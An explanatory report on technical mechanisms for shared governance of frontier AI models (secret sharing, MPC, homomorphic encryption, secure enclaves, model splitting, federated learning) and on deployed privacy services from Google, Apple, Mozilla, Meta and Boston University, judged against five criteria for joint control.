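# Shared governance of frontier AI models: what had been demonstrated by the end of 2026

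## What shared governance of a model means and which tools were proposed for it

Shared governance of an artificial intelligence (AI) model means that several independent parties control its training or use, and that the technology itself prevents any one of them from acting without the others' agreement. The parties could be companies that paid for a model together, a company and its regulator, or research institutes that answer to different governments. Developers usually either keep a model closed and decide alone who uses it, or publish it and let anyone who downloads a copy decide. *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, comments that the non-profit OpenMined submitted to a US telecommunications agency in 2024, presented shared governance as a third option.

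A model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers learned from data, and an architecture, which fixes the order of the additions and multiplications that combine the weights with an input. Running an input through to an output is a forward pass. In training, this is followed by a backward pass, in which the computer measures the error in the output, traces it back through the model's layers and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Inference, the use of the finished model, needs only forward passes. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters and that the arithmetic needs direct access to their values. This makes joint control difficult, because anyone with a full readable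 copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without asking anybody.

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) set a strict standard, under which two or more parties train a model jointly and each must consent to every forward and backward pass. Neither one-time permission at the outset nor a right to inspect the records afterwards meets that standard. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) kept the requirement that all parties agree but dropped the pass-by-pass wording. It also referred to training *or* inference, so an arrangement that covers only one of the two would count.

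OpenMined loosened the rule further. In its example, a company, a national regulator and an ethics committee share control, and a use goes ahead if two of the three approve. No party can act alone, but none has a veto, meaning the power to stop a computation by withholding something it needs, because the other two can outvote it.

The reasons for wanting shared governance have changed over time. Martic and colleagues worried about theft, because a model that has trained for months or years is valuable and a complete copy is easy to steal. Reuel and colleagues later considered investors who each set requirements on how a shared model is trained, and state-backed institutes that collaborate across borders.

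### Hiding a model and controlling it

The tools people proposed for shared governance come from work on data privacy, which aims to hide information. Hiding a model from someone is different from giving someone a say over it, and a commercial example shows how large the difference can be.

A company can run its model on somebody else's machines inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area designed so that the machines' operator cannot read its contents. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a page of the chipmaker's documentation, lists who can do what in such a deployment. The operator has no access to the unencrypted weights, the keys or the decrypted memory, and the customer who sends in data cannot see the weights either. The model provider defines which software may run and the conditions for releasing the keys, so it still decides alone what the model does. NVIDIA has described this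 sort of protection for Google's Gemini models on customers' own premises.

The operator's one remaining power is a veto over the machine. It can switch the machine off, block the network or refuse to launch the workload. This hardly lets it veto use of the model, because a provider that still has the weights can take them to another data centre.

Joint control is also possible without secrecy, at least in theory. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI and catastrophic risk, gives the simple example of a program that starts only after several users have typed their passwords. Nothing about the program is hidden, so a user with a full copy of the code could delete the password check. In practice, joint control needs some secrecy, because it fails once any one party holds everything needed to run the program, but secrecy does not require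 joint control.

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, made the same distinction in terms of information flows. They defined input privacy as the ability to process information without being able to read it, and flow governance as a guarantee to everyone with a legitimate concern that the information will be used only as intended. They noted that a system can protect and verify its inputs and outputs without settling who has the authority to change the flow. They compared flow governance to a safety-deposit box that needs more than one key.

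People whose work goes into a model face a similar gap. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), a study of creative communities, separates consent to training from governance of the resulting model, which covers who may access, modify, deploy or withdraw it. A contributor can have a full say over whether their work is used for training and still have no say in how the model is governed.

### Secret sharing and computing on shares

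Secret sharing splits a number into shares so that anyone with too few shares learns nothing about the number. The simplest version, additive sharing, uses clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to zero when they reach a fixed limit called the modulus.

Take a single weight of 0.37 and a modulus of 1,000. Shares have to be whole numbers, so multiply the weight by 100 to get 37. Now draw a random number between 0 and 999, say 812, and give it to Alice. Bob gets whatever makes the two add up to 37 on the clock:

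37 − 812 = −775, which wraps round to 225.

Alice and Bob recover the weight by adding their shares. The sum is 812 + 225 = 1,037, which wraps round to 37. Bob learns nothing about the weight from 225 alone, because each possible weight corresponds to a different share for Alice, and all of those shares are equally likely. If the weight were 500, for example, Alice's share would be 275. Alice likewise learns nothing from her share alone.

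Alice and Bob can also calculate with the weight without putting it back together, so the method does more than store secrets. Suppose a second weight, 0.05, is written as 5 and split into shares of 640 for Alice and 365 for Bob. Each adds their own two shares. Alice gets 812 + 640 = 1,452, which wraps to 452, and Bob gets 225 + 365 = 590. Their results add up to 1,042, which wraps to 42 and stands for 0.42, the correct sum. Multiplying two secret numbers takes more work, because the product mixes Alice's shares with Bob's and they have to exchange messages to compute it.

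A protocol that carries out a whole calculation this way is a form of secure multi-party computation (MPC). *SoK* (2020), a survey of privacy-preserving training, defines MPC as a way for parties who distrust one another to jointly compute a function while revealing nothing private beyond its result. This is useful for governance because, if a model's weights exist only as shares, every pass through the model requires all the shareholders to take part, and any one of them can veto it by stopping. Reuel and colleagues sketch such a scheme, in which a model's creator splits each parameter into shares and hands them out.

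This arrangement depends on two conditions. The shareholders must not collude, because they could pool their shares into a complete copy of the model and run it from then on without any protocol. The people who need a say must also do the computing, which is often not how privacy researchers set things up. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes a medical classifier that three dedicated computing parties trained on shares in about 20 minutes. The institutions that owned the data only handed in their shares and did not need to stay online. Their data stayed secret, as intended, but they could not stop the training by going offline, so any veto belonged to the three computing parties.

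### Encryption with a jointly held key

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so an outsider can train or run an encrypted model without reading it. Martic and colleagues noted that several other parties can split the decryption key among themselves and so keep control over how the model is used.

*HE-OFT* (2026), a method for jointly adapting a model under encryption, shows how such a key works. Each party generates its own key share. The protocol combines the shares into one public key that anyone can use to encrypt, and nobody ever assembles the matching secret key. Decryption requires contributions from a fixed number *t* of the *N* parties, and any *t* − 1 of them learn nothing. In the method's implementation, *t* equals *N*, so every party can veto decryption. With a smaller *t*, decryption requires only a quorum, much like OpenMined's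 two out of three.

Unlike with secret shares, anyone can keep computing on the encrypted numbers, but no one can read the answer without the key holders. In long calculations, the key holders also have a veto before decryption. In the encryption scheme that *HE-OFT* uses, each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels, and restoring them takes a collective refresh to which every party contributes. Any party can therefore stall the computation by refusing to take part in the refresh.

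The long-standing objection to both methods has been their overhead. Martic and colleagues put the computing overhead per multiplication at more than 1,000 times for HE and more than 24 times for MPC, and noted that MPC also requires the parties to exchange more than 16 bytes to multiply two 16-bit numbers. They concluded that neither method could train a large neural network. Six years later, Reuel and colleagues still cited slowdowns of 100 times for the best encrypted deep learning, and in 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged HE too immature for inference at the scale and speed that AI services require.

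### Enclaves, attestation and key release

A secure enclave avoids most of that overhead because the processor works on unencrypted numbers inside it, and the hardware protects them. As OpenMined explains it, the manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, and in theory nobody can extract the key without breaking the chip. Outsiders can then encrypt data so that only this chip can decrypt it. The chip also encrypts whatever it writes to memory, so the machine's administrator sees nothing useful.

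This only helps if the enclave is running the right program. Attestation provides a way to check. The hardware signs a report containing a fingerprint of the running software, and anyone who relies on the enclave can compare it with the fingerprint they expect. Key release combines the two mechanisms. The weights are stored encrypted on disk, and a key service releases the decryption key only to an enclave whose report matches an agreed policy.

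In ordinary commercial use, a single company writes that policy. To use the same machinery for shared governance, several parties would have to agree on the program and check the attestation for themselves. They would also have to either hold separate pieces of the key or have the program require a signed approval from each of them before it runs anything. One of OpenMined's examples has thousands of participants and allows a use once a set percentage of them approve. Another opens the vote to a whole country and lets any two people approve a use. The hardware can enforce whichever rule the parties choose, but this flexibility is also a weakness because someone can update the program or amend the policy. If one party can do so alone, it can bypass the others' approval.

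### Dividing the model or the training

Martic and colleagues proposed something cheaper than cryptography, which they called model splitting: each party holds a different part of the weights, in readable form, and no party can run the whole. In their example Alice has the first layer of the model and Bob has the rest. A training step goes like this:

1. Alice runs the input through her layer.
2. She sends the resulting intermediate values, called activations, to Bob.
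3. Bob finishes the forward pass, measures the error and works backwards as far as Alice's layer.
4. He sends the correction signals, called gradients, to Alice.
5. Alice updates her layer.

If either of them stops, the model stops too. The overhead is small, but the guarantee is much weaker than a cryptographic one. Bob holds everything except one layer and may be able to train a substitute for it, so the strength of the veto depends on how hard that retraining is. Martic and colleagues ran experiments to measure this difficulty.

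Split learning also places consecutive layers of a model with different parties, but usually to keep the raw data with its owner. In *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026), a client turns its data into activations, adds noise to protect them, and uploads them with substitute labels to a chain of trainers who hold successive layers. Training then continues without the client, so the data stays private but its owner has nothing left to withhold.

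Federated learning is the most widely known member of this family. *Mahiru* (2022), a design for data-exchange systems, describes how it works. A coordinator sends the model to each site that holds data, the site updates the weights locally without sending its data elsewhere, and the coordinator combines the results and sends the model out again. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), which reports on joint training across three laboratories, treats each client's access to the global model as a leakage risk. For governance, this access is worse than a leak, because a participant with a complete copy can run the model without anyone's consent. *ARCHES* had already observed in 2020 that federated methods give individual participants no special power over the process.

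| Tool | What a single party holds | What that party could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| MPC on secret shares | Random-looking shares of every weight | Its part in each calculation |
| HE with a joint key | A share of the decryption key | Decryption of the result, unless a quorum can do without it |
| Secure enclave | Whatever the key-release policy gives it | Its approval or its piece of the key, if the policy requires one |
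| Model splitting | Some of the layers, in readable form | Its layers, until somebody retrains them |
| Split learning for privacy | Its data, or some of the layers | Often nothing, once the data owner has uploaded |
| Federated learning | The whole model, plus its own data | Its future updates |

### The idea from 2018 to 2026

For some years after Martic and colleagues' work, the literature on shared governance mostly gave reasons to want it. *ARCHES* imagined two rival institutes, each granting the other some control over how it uses a risky technology. It also raised a lasting practical worry that parties who can each halt a system may halt it so often that it is not worth sharing. In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues presented the privacy tools as a single toolkit for AI governance, useful for both outside audits and collective control. They suggested that a firm might prove it complies with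 a rule by sharing governance with an outside body, which would then know how and when the model runs. Researchers' access to sensitive models could also require approval from several parties.

A related proposal applies joint consent to chips rather than individual models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considered hardware that starts a large training run only after all the required parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures, like the locks that require more than one person to release a nuclear weapon. It called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It also made the strongest argument against it, which is that a veto spreads power by stopping lone actors but also gives a great deal of power to each veto holder, any of whom can block a useful project.

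The same work noted that veto holders need to know what they are voting on, but the details may be commercially or personally sensitive. Privacy tools make this problem worse because a party that computes on secret shares sees neither the question nor the answer. It can consent to a program or a category of user, but hardly to a particular use.

Little had been demonstrated by 2024. Reuel and colleagues found relatively little work on model splitting for governance, noted that AI applications of MPC and HE were usually meant to protect privacy, and called the enclave route hypothetical. They asked for proofs of concept for all of these. OpenMined was more hopeful that year. It acknowledged that the end-to-end system did not exist, but said that most of the components did and that production scale could be two to three years away.

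*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reported trial work with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. In August 2026, OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* announced a test in which the evaluator could not see the weights and the developer could not see the questions. Shared control of training runs had advanced little. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated multi-party cryptographic control as speculative, the lowest of four grades, and found no prototype. Nobody had settled how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, who chooses the signatories or how much delay the signatures would add. For models already in service, *Beyond Training* (2026) catalogued twenty mechanisms, from usage metering to emergency off-switches, but did not include joint consent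 by several parties.

### Five criteria

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. A system counts as shared governance of such a model if it meets all of the following conditions:

1. **The parties are independent.** Three servers under one company's management are one party, however good the protocol between them. Collusion defeats MPC, and a common owner is the easiest form of collusion.
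2. **Each party's consent is necessary.** No one can train or run the model by going around the others. A quorum such as two out of three meets this only in a weaker form, because it prevents solo action without giving anyone a veto.
3. **Technology enforces the requirement.** A contract, a board vote or a promise may bind a company just as effectively in practice, but it works through penalties after the fact. The UK institute's testing of new models before release, which Ansari describes as resting on agreement with developers, falls on this side of the line.
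4. **The model is of frontier scale.** Overheads that are tolerable for a small medical classifier can be ruinous for a model with a trillion weights.
5. **The use is live and continuing.** A one-off trial can show that a mechanism works. Once it is over, a developer that has kept its weights is back in sole control.

A system can meet one criterion without meeting the others because they concern different things. Independence depends on the organisations involved, and no protocol can supply it. Scale depends largely on how much computation a method needs, and the methods with the strongest mathematical guarantees have needed the most. Enclaves run much closer to ordinary speed, but whether they require consent depends on a policy that somebody writes and may be able to change.

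Necessity is probably the easiest of the five to overstate, because it depends on every copy of the weights, including any outside the protected system. In the scheme that Reuel and colleagues sketch for MPC, the model's creator has the complete model before splitting it. If the creator keeps the original, the other shareholders can veto only the use of the shared version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention a stricter practice for models with dangerous capabilities, in which the weights stay confidential from the start of training and even their owner has no direct access to them. They offer it as a defence against theft, but it would also prevent the creator from keeping a separate copy.

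## Cryptography, federated learning and split learning in use for data privacy

Google, Apple, Mozilla and Boston University all run services in which cryptography or secure hardware stops the operator from reading individual people's data. These services provide evidence of how privacy tools behave outside the laboratory, over years and across very large numbers of devices. *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy‑enhancing technologies*, an OECD policy paper, distinguishes between using such tools to improve a model with data that stays confidential and using them to create or share a model that itself stays confidential. Shared governance needs something closer to the second use. The four operators either train models on confidential data or compute statistics and look-ups without training a model.

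### Secure aggregation in Google's keyboard

Google introduced federated learning in 2016. It has since used the method on Android for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and smart replies, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). In the original design, each phone returned only its changes to the weights of a small language model, but these changes could still reveal something about what the phone's owner had typed. Google therefore added secure aggregation, an MPC protocol that shows the server the sum of the phones' changes but no individual change.

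Suppose phones A, B and C need to report changes of 4, 7 and 2 to a single weight. They use the clock arithmetic of secret sharing, again with a modulus of 1,000.

1. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. A and B agree on 310, A and C on 845, and B and C on 126.
2. Within each pair, the phone that comes earlier in the alphabet adds the mask to its change and the other subtracts it.
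3. A sends 4 + 310 + 845 = 1,159, which wraps round to 159.
4. B sends 7 − 310 + 126 = −177, which wraps round to 823.
5. C sends 2 − 845 − 126 = −969, which wraps round to 31.
6. The server adds 159 + 823 + 31 = 1,013, which wraps round to 13, the sum of 4, 7 and 2.

Each mask is added to the total once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. A single message looks like a random number to the server.

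Phones often lose their connection, and then the masks no longer cancel. If C disappears before sending anything, the server has 159 + 823 = 982, which still contains the 845 and the 126 that C would have subtracted. To allow for this, the phones secret-share the information behind their masks with one another at the start. If enough phones remain, the server can use their shares to work out C's masks and remove them, which leaves 982 − 971 = 11, the sum of 4 and 7. *DisAgg* (2026) describes the work this takes in the original protocol as quadratic, so doubling the number of phones roughly quadruples it. Later designs reduce the work, for example by leaving the unmasking to a small committee.

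This tolerance of missing phones is essential for a keyboard. It also rules out a veto, because the designers made sure that no single phone's absence could stop the calculation.

In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe training and deploying more than twenty models for Gboard, Google's keyboard, each with between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights. They aimed for 6,500 phones per round, drawn from groups estimated at 0.8 to 16.6 million devices, and training took several thousand rounds. Every model had differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person took part. Only two also used secure aggregation. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes an efficient version of secure aggregation as handling models with millions of weights and thousands of devices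 per round.

A model with a trillion weights is more than 150,000 times as large as the largest of these models. The difference in difficulty is even greater, because in secure aggregation the phones train the model with its weights unencrypted, and the cryptography only adds up the results.

Google keeps control throughout. It chooses the model, writes the software for the phones and the server, receives the sum and keeps the finished weights. Users can opt out, but this only withdraws their own data.

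### Google's move to enclaves

By September 2026, Google was training Gboard models with a different system, described by Daly and colleagues, in which phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it once. A key service running in secure enclaves releases the decryption key only to programs named in an access policy attached to the upload. The policy contains the full text of the training program. Before sending anything, a phone checks that the policy appears in a public log, which outside auditors can also read.

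The old design limited the size of the models because phones had to do the training, and Google had to wait until enough phones were available. With the new design, Google trains Gboard models faster and gets better accuracy under tighter privacy limits.

It also restricts Google in a way that secure aggregation did not, since users of secure aggregation could not verify what the server did with the sum. As long as the enclaves are secure, Google cannot collect data under one policy and then run a different program on it. But Google still writes the policies and can publish a new one for the next upload without any outside body's approval, though outsiders can inspect it and phone owners can opt out. The finished model leaves the enclave in readable form and goes to whoever ran the training.

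Google has kept cryptography for simpler calculations. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) presents a protocol for collecting statistics from phones. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and small committees of phones hold the hints needed to decrypt the total. Older protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds, which limited their use. The new protocol runs inside enclaves, and an attacker who breaks the hardware still has to get past the encryption. Google announced the protocol for measuring how well warnings work in SafetyCore, an Android service that alerts users to unwanted content.

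The arrangement resembles a jointly held key, since the server cannot decrypt the total without the committees. But the committee members are phones that run a protocol automatically, and their owners do not decide whether a particular statistic should be computed.

### Apple's encrypted look-ups

Apple uses homomorphic encryption (HE) to let a device get information from Apple's servers without revealing what it is looking for. The uses Apple lists are caller identification, company logos in the Mail app, checks of web addresses against parental controls, and Enhanced Visual Search, which recognises landmarks in a user's photos. Kun's post on public reactions to HE dates the photo feature to October 2024. Rishi and Mughees (2025) reported in *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* that Apple's encrypted features run on more than a billion devices.

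In Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, a small model on the device finds a region of a photo that might show a landmark and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The device encrypts this list and sends it to Apple. The server multiplies the encrypted numbers by the corresponding numbers for known landmarks and adds up the products, which gives an encrypted similarity score for each landmark. The device decrypts the scores and picks the best match. The decryption keys stay on the device, according to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*.

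This search is a light workload for homomorphic encryption (HE). It involves only one layer of multiplication, and one number in each product is unencrypted because Apple can read its own database. Encrypting the whole search was still too slow. Rishi and Mughees wanted tens of thousands of queries a second, with less than a megabyte of traffic for each. An earlier system that used only HE handled 909 queries a second at about 17 megabytes each, on a test database of 3.2 million entries with 10,000 processor cores.

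Apple's solution was to search less of the database. The device tells the server which section to search. To hide that hint, it also sends fake queries and routes everything through a relay run by another company. In the same test, this raised the rate to more than 25,000 queries a second, at 0.56 megabytes each. These figures come from a benchmark, not from Apple's live traffic.

Each look-up needs both the user and Apple, since the user can switch off the photo feature and Apple can decline to answer. But the user's key protects only the user's query. Apple can still read, change or withdraw the database, and search it for its own purposes, without any user's agreement.

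### Wage statistics in Boston

Boston University and the Boston Women's Workforce Council have used secure multiparty computation (MPC) since 2015 to measure pay gaps in the city without seeing any single employer's payroll. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* describes the method. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up all the employers' random numbers and passes on only their sum. The university subtracts this from the sum of the disguised totals to get the true total.

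The 2025 survey covered 125,000 employee records from 101 organisations, or about 11% of employees in the metropolitan area, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Neither the university nor the third party can produce the statistics alone, so each has a veto over the result. If they colluded, they could uncover any employer's figures. Employers take part voluntarily, and the survey goes ahead without those that withhold their data.

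Massachusetts has since adopted the technology for a statewide report, but control is no longer divided there. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025) describes a state system where companies submit anonymised payroll data. Under the rules in the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs*, however, employers upload copies of their federal workforce forms as PDFs or images, and the forms from private companies currently contain no pay data.

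The office's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) says that a single research team then stores the files on computers that it never connects to the internet, extracts the numbers with text-recognition software and corrects some of them by hand before analysing them with MPC. The report covers about 760,000 employees in the private and non-profit sectors and 71,000 in government, far more than the Boston survey. But the people who run the protocol already have the readable forms, so while MPC may limit the damage from a security breach, it gives no one outside the team a say in how the data is used.

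### Two organisations behind Firefox's measurements

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted to find out which websites load slowly without learning who visits them. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) explains that the browser splits each measurement into two shares and sends them to different servers. The protection depends on independent organisations running those servers, so Mozilla could not do this alone. It chose Divvi Up, a service of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to operate one of the servers.

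Each server adds up its own shares, as Alice and Bob did with their weights, and only the two totals are combined. The servers also check a mathematical proof that each hidden measurement lies within an allowed range. In a survey of people's heights, for example, this check would reject a height of 400 centimetres but would not detect a false height within the range.

*Production Multi-Party Computation via the Distributed Aggregation Protocol* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) describes the service as processing billions of contributions from Firefox and other applications. In their talk, Geoghegan and Jones put the total at 4.5 billion reports in more than three years of continuous operation, with peaks of 450 million a week. They estimated that running the helper, the lighter of the two servers, at 100 million reports a week would cost about $2,000 a month in cloud fees, or less than $5 per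 million reports.

An earlier ISRG service used the same technique to measure how well Covid-19 exposure apps worked. It went into production in late 2020 and, according to ISRG, processed more than 12 billion measurements. Despite this experience, Geoghegan and Jones wrote that practical uses of MPC remain rare.

The protocol's draft standard, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), lists the threats that the protocol does not prevent. One is that the operator of either server can block the result by refusing to hand over its part of the total. In shared governance this refusal serves as a veto, though privacy engineers count it as a weakness. The operators also have some say over the terms, because they can decline a task if, for instance, it would release totals for groups so small that individuals could be identified.

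Each operator can also change the result by any amount by submitting a false total, because the protocol guarantees a correct answer only if both servers are honest. In a jointly run model, this could be worse than a refusal, since the other parties would notice if the model stopped but might not notice if it were subtly altered.

The operators' independence also has to extend to their suppliers. Geoghegan and colleagues point out that if both operators kept unencrypted shares with the same cloud company, that company could reconstruct the measurements.

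Within these limits, Firefox's measurement system gives separate organisations real joint control over data. The system is in daily use, and its cryptography requires each organisation to cooperate. But their veto applies only to measurements that go through the protocol. Mozilla writes the browser and could, in principle, release a version that sends the data straight to its own servers.

### The five criteria applied

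None of these services involves a model anywhere near frontier scale. They differ more on the other four criteria.

| Service | Independent parties | Who can stop it alone | What the technology enforces | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, secure aggregation | Google and phone owners | Google | The server sees only sums | Deployed by 2023 |
| Gboard, enclaves | Google and phone owners | Google | Only published programs can read the data | In production in 2026 |
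| Apple look-ups | Apple and each user | Apple; users can stop only their own queries | Apple cannot read the query | Photo search since 2024 |
| Boston wage survey | The university and a third party | Either | Neither can unmask an employer alone | Since 2015, in periodic rounds |
| Massachusetts report | None: one team runs the analysis | The team | Confidentiality during analysis | Yearly since 2025 |
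| Firefox measurements | Two server operators | Either | Neither can read a measurement or produce a total alone | More than three years by mid-2026 |

The two systems with a real veto, one in Boston and one at Firefox, only compute statistics. Google alone makes the decisions when a model is trained.

### From joint control of data to joint control of a model

OpenMined argued in 2024 that most of the components for shared governance already existed. In Firefox, separate organisations have run a joint protocol reliably for years at a modest price, which supports part of this claim. Extending that arrangement to a large model is difficult for several reasons.

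The developer of a large model normally has the original copy from the start. Mozilla has no equivalent copy of the measurements Firefox collects, because Firefox splits each one on the user's own computer and no organisation ever has the full set in readable form.

In the Firefox protocol, the servers may count each report only once and, by default, release each batch only once, so every new total needs both operators again. But if a model's weights leaked once, whoever obtained them could keep using the model without another leak.

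The Firefox servers mostly add shares, which takes fewer resources than the multiplications that make up much of a neural network. The deployed systems avoid this problem by running their neural networks outside the cryptography. Gboard's networks train on readable weights, on phones or inside enclaves, and Apple's landmark detector runs on the user's own device. The billions of reports that Divvi Up has processed are therefore good evidence of the resources needed for private sums, but not of those needed to run a language model on shared or encrypted weights.

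Mozilla and ISRG's years of smooth cooperation over page-loading times are also weak evidence of how parties to a frontier model would behave if they disagreed. Mozilla sought a partner that would keep it from reading its users' data, and ISRG's mission is to provide that kind of service. Parties to a frontier model might want different things from it, and one party's refusal could cost another a great deal of money.

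### Federated and split learning between institutions

Joint training by hospitals or banks comes closer to this situation, because each participant is an organisation with its own interests. Daly and colleagues mention federated systems that train on medical records from several hospitals, and others that train on financial data from several banks to detect fraud. Participants in federated learning usually have access to a full copy of the model. Intel's OpenFL, which is designed to run in enclaves at the participants' own sites, avoids this problem by hiding the model from them. This protects the model's owner but does not by itself give the participants a vote.

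Split learning could do more, because each organisation would hold layers that the others lack. None of the services above uses it, so they provide no evidence of how it performs in practice. The OECD's summary of its paper lists federated learning, MPC, HE and secure enclaves among the main tools, but not split learning.

A split-learning service in a hospital network or a telecoms company would count as shared governance only if the organisations kept the model's layers apart after training, because a veto over training ends once the model is trained. They would also have to run the service on separate premises for real patients or customers. A simulation on one laboratory's machines can measure accuracy and network traffic, and a trial between institutions can show that the connection works. Neither shows that the institutions would still depend on one another once one of them could train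 a replacement for the layers it lacks.

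## AI services that run in secure enclaves

Apple, Google and Meta offer services in which a large language model answers people's requests inside a secure enclave. The models are too large to run on a phone. Requests can contain private messages or the contents of the user's screen, and an ordinary server would expose these to the company running it. Enclaves are fast enough to run much larger models than the one in Google's keyboard, and they hide requests from the companies' own staff.

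Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three roles in such a service. The model owner usually built the model, the data owner sends the requests, and the service provider supplies the machines. If a different organisation filled each role, each might be able to resist the others. But Google and Meta each own the model and the machines. Apple ran its service entirely in its own data centres until June 2026, when it announced that its largest model would run in Google's.

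### Three consumer services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for the models on its devices. It originally ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the extension to Google Cloud, where the servers combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and Titan, a Google security chip. The GPUs belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

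These servers run AFM Cloud Pro, the top tier of Apple's new range of models, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go*. The Next Web reported that the model has 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple's head of AI, Amar Subramanya, compared its quality to that of Google's frontier Gemini models, but Apple had not yet published benchmarks. If the reported size is right, enclaves can serve a model of roughly frontier scale.

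Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while the programs that receive and route requests run in AMD enclaves. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) refers to millions of queries per second, but this is the capacity of Google's infrastructure, not the service's measured traffic.

Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025 (*Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp*). The service summarises unread messages, suggests wording for new ones, and powers Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta's AI, according to PPC Land. It uses AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

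| Service | Introduced | Model | Hardware | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own data centres | 2024 | Apple's server models | Apple chips | A public log and the software of every release |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | Preview planned for summer 2026 | AFM Cloud Pro | Intel, NVIDIA Blackwell, Google Titan | Apple has promised the same access to software |
| Google Private AI Compute | November 2025 | Gemini | AMD, Google TPUs | Software fingerprints and audit findings |
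| WhatsApp Private Processing | Announced April 2025 | Models that Meta keeps private | AMD, NVIDIA H100 | A log at Cloudflare; eligible researchers can inspect the programs |

Businesses can buy similar protection. In September 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere added it to Model Vault, a product that gives each customer a separate installation. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the aim was to hide customers' data from Cohere as well as from the cloud company. Cohere planned to publish the software so that auditors could check that it does not record or export anything.

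A much smaller company, sol pbc, rents AMD and NVIDIA hardware in Microsoft's Azure cloud to process entries from its journal app. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the service runs the same small model that customers with newer computers can run at home. The enclave therefore protects the privacy of customers who use it but gives no one control over the model.

### How WhatsApp handles a request

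Suppose a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last revised in October 2026, describes what happens:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential. This proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose it is.
2. The phone asks for a connection through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay removes the phone's internet address, and Meta's systems choose a server without knowing who the user is.
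3. The phone sends a random number. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and the AMD processor signs a report that covers the public key, the random number and the fingerprints of the running software.
4. The phone checks AMD's signature and the random number. It also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed the fingerprint of each piece of software, and that none of the software has expired or been withdrawn.
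5. If any check fails, the phone refuses the connection. Otherwise it agrees a temporary key with the enclave and uses it to encrypt the messages.
6. A program in the enclave decrypts the messages and passes them to a language model in another enclave. The two enclaves check each other's attestation and encrypt the link between them.
7. The summary returns to the phone in encrypted form. The enclaves have no permanent storage for messages, and they lose access to them when the session ends.

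The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The public key in the report prevents an unprotected machine from passing off a genuine enclave's report as its own. To continue a conversation, the phone has to resend the earlier messages, because the enclave does not keep them.

Meta makes an exception for web searches. When a model needs current information, it writes a query of up to 100 characters and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query. Users can see the queries or turn searches off.

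### What a public log adds

A phone can use attestation to check which program is running, but it also needs a way to determine which programs are acceptable. If the operator could decide this in private, it could send one person's messages to a special version that copied them. A public log makes that hard to do unnoticed. The operator has to record the fingerprint of every version in a list that it cannot later edit, and phones reject any version not on the list. Researchers can then look for a malicious version if they can also obtain the software behind the fingerprint.

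In 2024, Apple promised to publish the software for every version of Private Cloud Compute in use, and to have devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking these claims.

Meta shares its programs with eligible researchers, but not its models or system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model). Researchers can therefore tell from the log that a model has changed, but not how its behaviour has changed. Cloudflare keeps Meta's log as a simple list. Many public logs link their entries in a structure called a Merkle tree, which lets outsiders prove that nobody has removed or altered an entry. Without that structure, outsiders have to rely more on Cloudflare's honesty.

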